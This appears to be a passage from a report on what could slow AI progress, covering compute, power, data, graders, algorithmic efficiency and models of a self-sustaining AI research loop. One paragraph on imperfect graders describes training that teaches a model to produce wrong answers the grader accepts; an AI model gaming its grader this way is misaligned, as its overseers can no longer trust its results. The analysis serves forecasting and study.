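If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a 30-fold increase in cost is offset in one and a half to two years. A task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later. This may be too optimistic for real work, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

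The two positions are largely compatible, because Ord describes the newest abilities and Epoch AI describes fixed ones. A company that can wait two years will pay little for what today's best model does, but one competing to have the best cyber-defence can't wait. Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders to use more AI as prices fall. If every new generation of models needs longer reasoning, the best performance could stay expensive indefinitely while each task keeps getting cheaper. That would limit how widely people use the newest models more than what those models can do, especially while demand for tokens grows faster than supply.

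### The supply of tasks and graders

Reinforcement learning also uses up problems. A model learns only from problems it solves sometimes but not always, so developers need a steady supply of new ones at the right difficulty.

If the developer of the opening section's model, which has 1e12 parameters, spent another 1.8e26 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the run would need about 14 million problems, assuming 16 attempts at each and 100,000 tokens per attempt. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so each attempt takes 8e17 FLOP and the budget covers about 225 million attempts. With only 53,000 problems, the number that Khatri and colleagues used, the run would have to go through the whole set about 265 times. With attempts of a million tokens, it would need only a tenth as many problems, but tasks that long take much more work to design.

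Supplying a grader is often harder than supplying a problem. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that, outside mathematics and code, a task may have no reference answer, or may have several requirements that a response can partly meet. Developers can train another model to grade responses to such tasks, but that model makes mistakes, and training amplifies them. If the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers and the model gets a hard problem right only 0.1% of the time, about 91% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The training then mostly teaches the model to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts. Ding and Wang likewise argue that imperfect rewards limit how far a model can improve by learning from its own results.

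An agent's environment can also be unreliable. Ding and Wang give the example of a purchasing agent that searches for suppliers, compares prices, negotiates and pays on websites that sometimes return outdated information. If each of six steps works 90% of the time, even an agent that makes no mistakes succeeds only 53% of the time. If an agent does everything right in half of its attempts, the final score then provides only about a third of a bit of information about whether it did so, instead of one bit.

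None of this is a hard limit, since people can write more tests and build better simulations. But adding chips doesn't automatically produce those tests or simulations. If a developer has plenty of compute but no trustworthy way to grade legal advice, grading is the binding constraint on training a model to give it.

### Feedback that takes weeks

Some results take a long time to arrive no matter how fast the model works. Ord quotes the software engineer Steve Newman, who asks what happens when developers train models to manage month-long projects and get one bit of learning per month. Running thousands of projects in parallel gives thousands of bits, but the model still can't learn from any of them until the month is over.

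The delay limits how often the parameters can change in response to results. Khatri and colleagues' largest run took 7,400 training steps. At one step a month, the same run would take more than 600 years. Developers can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but results from an outdated version of the model are less useful. In those experiments, a lag of up to eight steps worked best. At eight steps a month, the run would still take 77 years. Larger batches could reduce the number of steps, though probably not to the few dozen that would fit a reasonable schedule.

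This applies only if the outside world sets the pace. A programming project that takes a person a month may take an AI a few hours, because it can write and test code much faster. But a crop takes a season to grow, and a company may not know for a year whether a new product will sell. For work like this, developers have to train on shorter tasks or simulations and hope that the skills carry over. An agent that learns to plan drug trials in a simulator can practise thousands of times a day, but it will also learn the simulator's mistakes.

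## How far better algorithms can replace hardware

When chips, power or data run short, developers can look for algorithms that need less of them. By one estimate, language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A hardware shortage would hardly matter if such gains continued on a fixed stock of chips. But many of the gains may have appeared only because training runs were growing, and the search for better algorithms also uses compute.

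### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

Researchers usually give algorithmic progress as a yearly rate. If one model needed 1e24 FLOP to reach a given test score in 2023, and another needed 1e22 FLOP to reach the same score in 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 100 in two years, or a factor of 10 per year.

Companies often keep their training compute secret, and a test that challenges one generation of models is too easy for the next. Researchers use the available data in two main ways. They choose a score and draw a line through the models that reached it with the least compute, or they fit a statistical model to many systems at once.

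*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to 230 systems and found that pretraining efficiency tripled each year. An updated 95% interval for the yearly gain is 1.5 to 64 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. Its main estimate is a sixfold gain a year, with a range of 2 to 50, and another method gave 20. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study.

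The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI fitted a trend line for each of 12 capability levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. The yearly gains ranged from 2× to 30,000×, with a median of 16× and a weighted average of 57×. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had produced the high average, but withdrew the claim after the average fell only to 44× without them. But newer models may also score well partly because developers train them for the tests.

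MIRI's figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can match an existing result with less compute. These developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. Catch-up figures therefore overstate how far better algorithms could advance the best models without more chips.

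The statistical method has its own weakness. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, writes in a review for Epoch AI that one of his models assumed every company had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. His best guess is still a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. A direct comparison of two models implies a smaller gain of two to five times a year. With the same training compute as GPT-3, the 2025 open model gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU.

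Ho thinks much of this progress comes from better training data. Cleaner text and better practice problems save compute just as a new algorithm does, but AI companies already spend billions of dollars on them. Some of the apparently free gain in efficiency therefore comes from data that developers have to buy.

### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much efficiency gains depend on the size of a training run. It defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) compute to perform as well as the old method does with C.

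They first removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied that all the changes combined would beat an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, by a factor of 21.7. The measured factor was 7.9, because the improvements overlapped.

They then trained both designs at several sizes. For an easy performance target the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and for a harder one 29 times less. They extended these trends to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, and combined them with other estimates:

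| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
| --- | --- |
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| A better balance of parameters and data (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two gains grow with scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. For runs of about 1e16 FLOP, algorithmic progress may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain attributed to hardware over ten years. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 survey showing a similar balance in older fields such as chess programs and SAT solvers, where gains from algorithms were about 50–100% as large as those from hardware.

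Scale-dependent gains can make efficiency appear to rise even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose developers train the same kind of transformer every year, but with more compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, its measured advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a slightly older transformer wouldn't grow.

The evidence for this is thin. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the transformer with only a sevenfold gain, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho also points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

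If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme formula:

capability = (the lesser of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone leaves capability at 10,000, while doubling both raises it to 40,000.

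The paper also gives a reason to doubt that the future would look like this. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing while they searched. In a long compute shortage, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs. The historical record can't show how well that would work, because compute has never stopped growing.

Finding better algorithms may itself require large training runs. A literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that the biggest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Training GPT-2 to reason, for instance, would probably have achieved little, so a laboratory with only small models might have abandoned the idea.

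### Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude

Estimates of the current rate don't show how far algorithms could eventually improve. In the research note on physical limits discussed earlier, Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. The estimate compares AI training with human learning:

| Step | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
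| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A human brain does about 1e24 FLOP of learning in a lifetime | – | Rough estimate |
| 2. GPT-6 will take 1e29 FLOP to train | – | Extrapolation from GPT-2 and GPT-4 |
| 3. Each operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in the brain, so the brain learns 100,000 times more efficiently | 5 | Assumption |
| 4. Better data and better designs could beat the brain | 4 to 10 | Guess |
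| 5. Total | 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12 | Addition |

None of these steps is a measurement. The first corresponds to about 1e15 FLOP per second for 30 years. Another estimate for the brain, in the section on energy, is 1e16 calculations per second, which would reduce the five orders of magnitude in step 3 to four.

Forethought wrote the second step in March 2025. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, but they are very unlikely to have used 1e29 FLOP, because all the AI chips in the world as of January 2026 would have needed about six months for a run that size at 16-bit precision. If a model trained with Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP learned as much as a person does, the gap in step 3 would be 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of 5.

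Step 3 also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped a newborn's brain. If much of what people know depends on that inheritance, 1e24 FLOP is too low a figure for human learning. One counterargument is that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge.

The fourth step supplies more than half of the total. Forethought's reasons for it are plausible. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, their brains face biological constraints such as limited energy, and evolution searched blindly for designs. But these reasons support a value above zero much better than they support any particular value between 4 and 10.

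The estimate still makes it unlikely that algorithms are close to a hard limit, because the brain suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. If all 12 orders of magnitude were available, they would last about 25 years at threefold progress a year and 12 years at tenfold. The 2.7 orders between Grok 4 and a human lifetime would last less than six years at the slower rate and less than three at the faster one. In either case, developers would still have to find the improvements.

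### Whether researchers can replace compute

AI systems might do the research that improves algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a loop in which AI improves its own software, and the improved AI does the next round of research faster. If the loop could continue without new chips, a hardware shortage wouldn't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.

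*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the conditions with this formula:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ, where F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r) and r = (σ − 1)/σ

A is algorithmic efficiency, K is the compute for experiments, and L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. F combines K and L into research effort, with γ as the weight on compute. θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of discovery. If φ is below 1, constant effort produces smaller percentage gains as the algorithms improve.

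As in the opening section's laboratory, the elasticity σ measures how readily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

Suppose AI could do all of the researchers' work, so that better algorithms meant more research labour, while the number of chips stayed the same. Whitfill and Wu show that progress would become explosive only if:

| Elasticity | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
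| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

For example, only the first condition holds when φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5. The last condition is very demanding, because if it held, human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. The companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute, but this can be interpreted in two ways.

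The first reading treats compute itself as the input. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. This suggests they were replacing labour with compute. The estimate of σ under this reading is 2.58.

The second reading treats the input as an experiment close in size to the company's largest training run. Those runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a larger share on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace them with labor. The estimate under this reading is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

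The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company and in every year. A later estimate is that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and other work outside final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't bias σ if it were the same factor throughout, but it could if the true ratio changed over time.

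*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a company could find out more by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and labour. Because that would be expensive, the paper also proposes asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

A newer model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of AI progress on research. More efficient AI does more research work per chip, while more capable AI leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. But by design, the model leaves out the possibility that a lack of compute for training or experiments blocks progress, so it can't be used to choose between the two estimates.

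### Harder ideas and weak feedback

Even with enough compute, research can slow because the easiest discoveries come first. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented this in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For AI to keep accelerating its own development, its contribution to research must grow faster than the problems get harder.

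In September 2026, Tom Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether it does, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the benchmark scale that Ho and colleagues developed. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so a tripling of effort goes with a tripling of efficiency.
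2. A tripling of efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 7 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must be enough to triple research effort again. That takes a rise of about 15% per point.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up.
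5. Growing fourfold over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold.

By these figures, a gain of 7 points would raise research effort less than twofold, so the loop would fade without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely too high. It also applies only to engineers' own work, which is one part of research. The top of the range in a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was a twofold speed-up. If that were the true figure, the gain per point would be only about 4%.

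But the threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort only triples, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop already meets it. Research effort may well have grown faster than that recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each ECI point to become more useful for research as models improve. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining in 2026, and provides very little evidence about 2028.

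One experiment suggests that current AI agents run out of ideas quickly. METR had them speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents' first gains were cheap, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and its returns fell much more slowly.

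AI may also be good at improving only some parts of training. Suppose two stages each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one stage by a factor of 1,000 but can't improve the other, total compute falls by slightly less than half. Further reductions would then depend almost entirely on the second stage.

### The time experiments take

A self-sustaining loop would still take time to go round. An improvement speeds up research only after developers have tested it, trained a new model with it and put that model to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how fast an initial improvement can grow under these conditions. However much research a company does, the growth rate can't exceed

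ln R / τ

where τ is the length of the development cycle and R is how much each cycle multiplies the improvement. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, the improvement can grow at most fourfold in a year. With a one-month cycle, it could grow about 4,000-fold. The model doesn't estimate R for real companies, but it shows why shortening the cycle can matter more than adding researchers. In the same model, a loop with a fixed set of methods eventually loses strength as the remaining improvements get harder.

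Outside software, AI also needs laboratories and equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research effort as

effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. A thousandfold increase in thinking alone would raise effort about 126-fold. The 0.7 comes from the share of American R&D spending that goes on labour, which includes a lot of hands-on work, so it is only a rough guide. The formula also assumes an elasticity of 1. If thinking were a poorer substitute for equipment, the increase could be far smaller.

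Running more tests at once doesn't make each one faster, as with month-long training tasks. A battery test of 2,000 charging cycles at two hours each takes five and a half months, whether a laboratory tests one battery or ten thousand. AI can avoid that wait only if it predicts the result well enough for people to skip the test. The same applies to a training method whose benefit appears only in a three-month run.

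## How to tell whether a bottleneck can be worked around

Most of the limits discussed so far leave some way round them, such as a different algorithm, a cheaper input or a longer wait. Five questions help to judge whether a workaround exists and will arrive in time. They go in this order because an early answer can settle the matter before anyone has to forecast anything:

1. Is the limit a theorem, a physical law, a property of one design, or a price?
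2. What does it assume?
3. Does it apply to the task people want done, or only to the worst case or the exact answer?
4. What could substitute for the scarce input, how fast is the substitute improving, and how long does it take to build?
5. What binds once people have relaxed this limit?

### Using the questions

Experts disagree about what kind of limit compute is. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Some researchers regarded it as an engineering problem that more scaling could solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. The word "compute" is too broad to settle this, because it covers both physical limits and limits on supply. Physical law sets a minimum for the heat released by erasing a bit, but today's chips are about 100,000 times above that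 minimum. The number of chips for sale next year depends on prices and factories.

A theorem or estimate holds only under its assumptions, so each assumption may offer a workaround. For example, the latency wall assumes a certain batch size, and a batch ten times larger moves the wall a hundredfold. Sometimes an assumption turns out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis apparently did in October 2026.

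Limits on exact answers often matter little in practice. Genewein and colleagues point out that no AI will play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching an impossibly large tree of games, yet programs play extremely well with far less computation. A limit would be more worrying if it also ruled out good approximations, but theorists know much less about limits of that kind. For many problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximation can be by finding it and running it. The lack of a known good approximation is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

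Substitutes can be hard to foresee. A data shortage was expected in 2024, but filtered and repeated web text moved the expected date to about 2028. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would relieve a shortage of text as well as of chips. But a substitute may itself need the scarce input, just as developing better algorithms requires chips for experiments.

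Relaxing one limit usually exposes another. Burtsev expects human review, capacity for experiments and running AI-written code securely to become bottlenecks as AI speeds up research. Suppose a company's AI agents write ten times as many code changes, but its reviewers can check only twice as many. If every change needs a review, the company can adopt only twice as many changes. One interviewed researcher expected human time to stop being a constraint once models could evaluate their own answers. If that happened, the company would need enough chips to test all the changes.

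### The time until a limit binds

The opening section's formula gave the time until a growing quantity reaches a fixed limit. If people also learn to use less of the scarce input, or its supply grows, the formula becomes

t = ln(headroom) / ln(growth in need / growth in relief)

where t is in years and both growth factors are per year. For the power that training needs, Epoch AI used growth of 4 times a year in training compute and 1.28 times a year in the energy efficiency of chips. The largest run therefore needs 4/1.28, or about 3.1, times as much power each year. If ten times as much power is available as the largest run uses now, the limit binds after

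ln(10) / ln(3.125) = 2.303 / 1.139 = 2.0 years

Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Years until power binds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 |
| 20 times the current power available instead of 10 | 2.6 |
| 100 times the current power available | 4.0 |
| Compute grows 5-fold a year | 1.7 |
| Compute grows 2-fold a year | 5.2 |
| Efficiency stops improving | 1.7 |
| Efficiency doubles every year | 3.3 |
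| Available power also grows 2.3-fold a year | 7.5 |
| Available power also grows 3-fold a year | 56 |

Doubling the available power delays the limit by only about seven months, because demand more than triples each year. Growth rates matter far more when supply grows nearly as fast as demand. Raising the growth of supply from 2.3-fold to 3-fold a year delays the limit by almost half a century, and above 3.125-fold the limit never binds. When the two growth rates are close, a forecast of when the limit will bind therefore needs a very wide range.

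One-off savings, such as the switch to 8-bit numbers, count toward the headroom, not the growth rate. In Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, that switch and longer runs together cut power needs sixfold. The forecast expected 8 GW for one company's run, about 300 times what Llama 3.1 used. The one-off savings raise the headroom to 1,800 times, which would last 6.6 years from mid-2024. With only 1 GW, it would still last 4.7 years.

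The first of these estimates puts the date in early 2031, which is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report projects that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW and that US plans will likely support runs of about 10 GW. It concludes that energy will probably not stop compute growth this decade. Power and chip supplies have so far grown faster than Epoch AI's forecast assumed, so the inputs need regular updating.

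We also have to compare t with how long it takes to build more supply. Epoch AI estimated that a company willing to pay for new power stations would have to plan three to five years ahead. If power binds in two years and new stations take four, a company that decides today faces two years of shortage. During that time its runs can grow only as fast as chips become more efficient, so they end at about a tenth of the size they would otherwise have reached. Ordering the stations two years earlier would have avoided the shortage.

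### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part matters. In its modern form, his law is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that the improved part used to take, and s is how many times faster it becomes.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 days of writing code and 40 of waiting for training runs. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 6 + 40 = 46 days, a speed-up of about 2.2. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the 40 days of waiting would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.5.

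| Share of time improved | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Fixing the next bottleneck also becomes more valuable. In the original project, doubling the speed of the training runs would have saved 20 days out of 100. Once the code is faster to write, it saves 20 out of 46.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same way. If code takes almost no time to write, the researchers might write a simulator that replaces half of the training runs, and the 40 days would shrink too. But AI may speed up fewer parts of research than people expect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of AI agents that lack "taste", so people would still have to make some of the decisions.

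### The end of Dennard scaling

For about three decades, computers got faster partly because of a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. It says what happens if engineers make a transistor 30% smaller in every dimension and also cut its voltage by 30%:

1. The transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip.
2. It switches in 70% of the time, so the chip can run about 1.4 times faster.
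3. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or 34%.
4. The power per transistor is 34% × 1.4, or about half, so the whole chip uses no more power than before.

Unmodified programs therefore ran faster on each new generation of chips. This stopped around 2005 because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A lower supply voltage would have required transistors that switch on at a lower voltage, and these leak exponentially more current when off. If the voltage stays the same and everything else continues as before, the chip's power doubles with every generation.

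*A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software*, a 2005 article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, reported that the major manufacturers had exhausted most of their traditional ways of speeding up processors and were turning to chips with several processors, or cores, that work in parallel.

The leakage was a physical limit on how fast a chip could run a single sequence of instructions, but some tasks can be split across several cores. This workaround was disappointing for ordinary software, because many programs don't divide easily and the extra cores still needed power. In the early 2010s, researchers projected that over five generations of chips, multicore designs would make typical parallel programs about 8 times faster under optimistic assumptions, compared with 32 times faster if speed had doubled every generation.

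Neural networks were a much better fit, since thousands of simple units can do their multiplications in parallel. Google's first TPU, in use since 2015, ran trained networks about 29 times faster than a general-purpose processor while using less than half the power. Clock speeds never resumed their old growth. An H100 runs at under 2 GHz, about half the clock speed of the fastest PC processors of 2004.

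### A workaround that failed

Intel and Hewlett-Packard had already tried another way to do more work in parallel. Their Itanium processor, launched in 2001, used long instructions that each contained several operations to carry out at once. Other chips used complicated circuits to find independent operations. Itanium's compiler, which translates software into instructions for the chip, was supposed to find them in advance.

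Itanium's design did well on highly regular scientific calculations. But with ordinary programs, it is hard to predict in advance which instructions will run and how long they will wait for memory. The computer scientist Donald Knuth later remarked that the compilers Itanium needed had turned out to be basically impossible to write. The chip never replaced the older processors as intended.

Itanium depended on compilers that nobody had yet written, so asking in the 1990s how long the substitute would take to build might have exposed this risk. A workaround deserves more confidence when someone has already shown every part of it working, even at a small scale. By that standard, 8-bit training is a safer answer to a power shortage than a new kind of computer.

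### The limits of perceptrons

A perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957, is a simple artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. A single perceptron that sees only two inputs can't tell whether exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights u and v and the threshold t:

1. If both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so t is at least 0.
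2. If only one input is 1, the output should be 1, so u and v are each greater than t.
3. Then u + v is greater than 2t, which is at least t.
4. If both inputs are 1, the perceptron therefore outputs 1, but the correct answer is 0.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results about machines in which a layer of fixed detectors, each taking input from part of a picture, feeds a single perceptron. For example, such a machine can tell whether a picture has an odd number of black pixels only if at least one detector takes input from every pixel.

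The theorems still hold, but adding layers removes the problem. For two inputs, one unit can detect "at least one" and another "both", and a third outputs 1 only if the first fires and the second doesn't. For a picture with 1,024 pixels, ten rounds of these small networks can merge the results in pairs, like the cup swaps in the section on transformers, and no unit takes more than two inputs.

Minsky and Papert knew that people could add layers to a perceptron. They suspected that doing so would be fruitless, but they presented this as an intuition, not a theorem. Their book, *Perceptrons*, helped discourage American funding agencies from supporting neural networks.

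Researchers lacked a good way to train several layers. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust it. The backward pass described in the opening section needs units whose output changes smoothly. The mathematics existed by 1970, but the method became popular only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on it in 1986.

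Someone asking the five questions in 1969 could have learned that the theorems applied to one design, but not that the workaround would take 17 years to catch on. The time-to-binding formula works for substitutes that improve at a measurable rate, such as more efficient chips, but not for inventions that nobody has made yet. Such cases are also a poor basis for estimating how often workarounds succeed, because people are more likely to retell stories about limits that someone overcame than about limits that held.

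### Seven bottlenecks from Google DeepMind

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that could slow or stop progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with factors that might counter each one. The last column here adds what someone would have to find out to judge whether the counter is strong enough:

| Bottleneck | Possible counters | What remains to be found out |
| --- | --- | --- |
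| Too little good data | Synthetic data, simulations, self-play, methods that need less data | How useful generated data is where no program can check it |
| Money and resources run short | Income from AI, better efficiency, more infrastructure | Whether income grows as fast as costs |
| Neural networks aren't enough | More research, with help from AI | Which abilities are missing |
| Research gets harder | AI researchers who need fewer experiments | Whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty |
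| AI can't form new concepts | Large groups of AIs, learning by interaction | Whether training on human work really prevents it |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman AI | AI-made tests, AI help for human graders | Whether those tests stay reliable |
| Society decides to slow down | Economic and military competition | How governments would respond to a serious accident |

Genewein and colleagues say how much each bottleneck matters is an open research question that depends on how well the countermeasures work and how that changes as AI improves. Their table doesn't include headroom, growth rates or building times, so we can't use it to calculate when any bottleneck will bind.

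They think the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor friction. Making chips denser took an 18-fold increase in the number of researchers. Training that many more people would take years, but a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work. This is a good answer to a shortage of researchers, but they acknowledge that the AI researchers would still have to run experiments.

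The idea that AI can't form new concepts comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, who argues that models trained on human writing inherit human concepts and may be unable to go beyond them. The report describes a thought experiment in which a modern model trains on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton. The report's prediction is that such a model is highly unlikely to discover general relativity. This is untested and hard to test, because far too little text survives from that period. Even if Lerchner is right, the limit wouldn't apply to work that needs only existing concepts.

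A deliberate slowdown doesn't fit any of the kinds in the first question. Governments or companies can choose or reverse one quickly, so extrapolating a growth rate won't predict it.

The table also treats the bottlenecks separately, although several of the workarounds compete for the same resources. Synthetic data, AI researchers and AI-made tests all need chips, so using them together worsens a chip shortage. Genewein and colleagues argue that progress would stall at exactly the human level only if several of these bottlenecks turned out to be impossible to work around. That seems more likely if one shortage can weaken several workarounds at once.

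### Signs that a constraint has begun to bind

Forecasts become less important once a constraint starts to affect what companies do. Four kinds of evidence are useful, but each has other possible explanations:

| Evidence | What to look for | What else could cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices | One input becomes more expensive compared with the others | Speculation, or a supplier with little competition |
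| Queues | Buyers who can pay have to wait longer | Duplicate orders |
| Idle equipment | Other inputs go unused | Poor planning or faulty software |
| Changed designs | Developers accept a disadvantage to use less of the input | The new design is simply better |

The price of renting a chip is a poor guide to which input is scarce, because it covers the processor, its memory, the building and the electricity. The 48% rise reported in 2026 suggested that demand was outgrowing supply, but separate prices for each input would be better evidence of which one was scarce.

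Queues can exaggerate a shortage. A developer who wants one data centre may apply for grid connections in three places and later withdraw two of the applications.

Idle equipment is especially useful for identifying the missing input. If finished chips sit in a warehouse because no data centre with electricity is ready for them, the bottleneck is power or construction. If a site has power but its racks are empty, the bottleneck is chips. If the chips are running but their arithmetic units are idle most of the time, the bottleneck is probably memory bandwidth or the links between chips.

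A design change is stronger evidence of a shortage when it has a clear drawback. A company that runs its own generators when grid power would be cheaper probably can't get a grid connection soon enough. A switch to 8-bit numbers is weaker evidence of a power shortage, because it also makes training faster and cheaper.

The best test is to see what happens when the supply of the scarce resource increases. If a new power station opens and a company's idle chips start running within weeks, power was the binding constraint; if they stay idle, something else was. Companies rarely publish how busy their chips are, so outsiders often have to infer it from prices, construction delays and the models that companies release.
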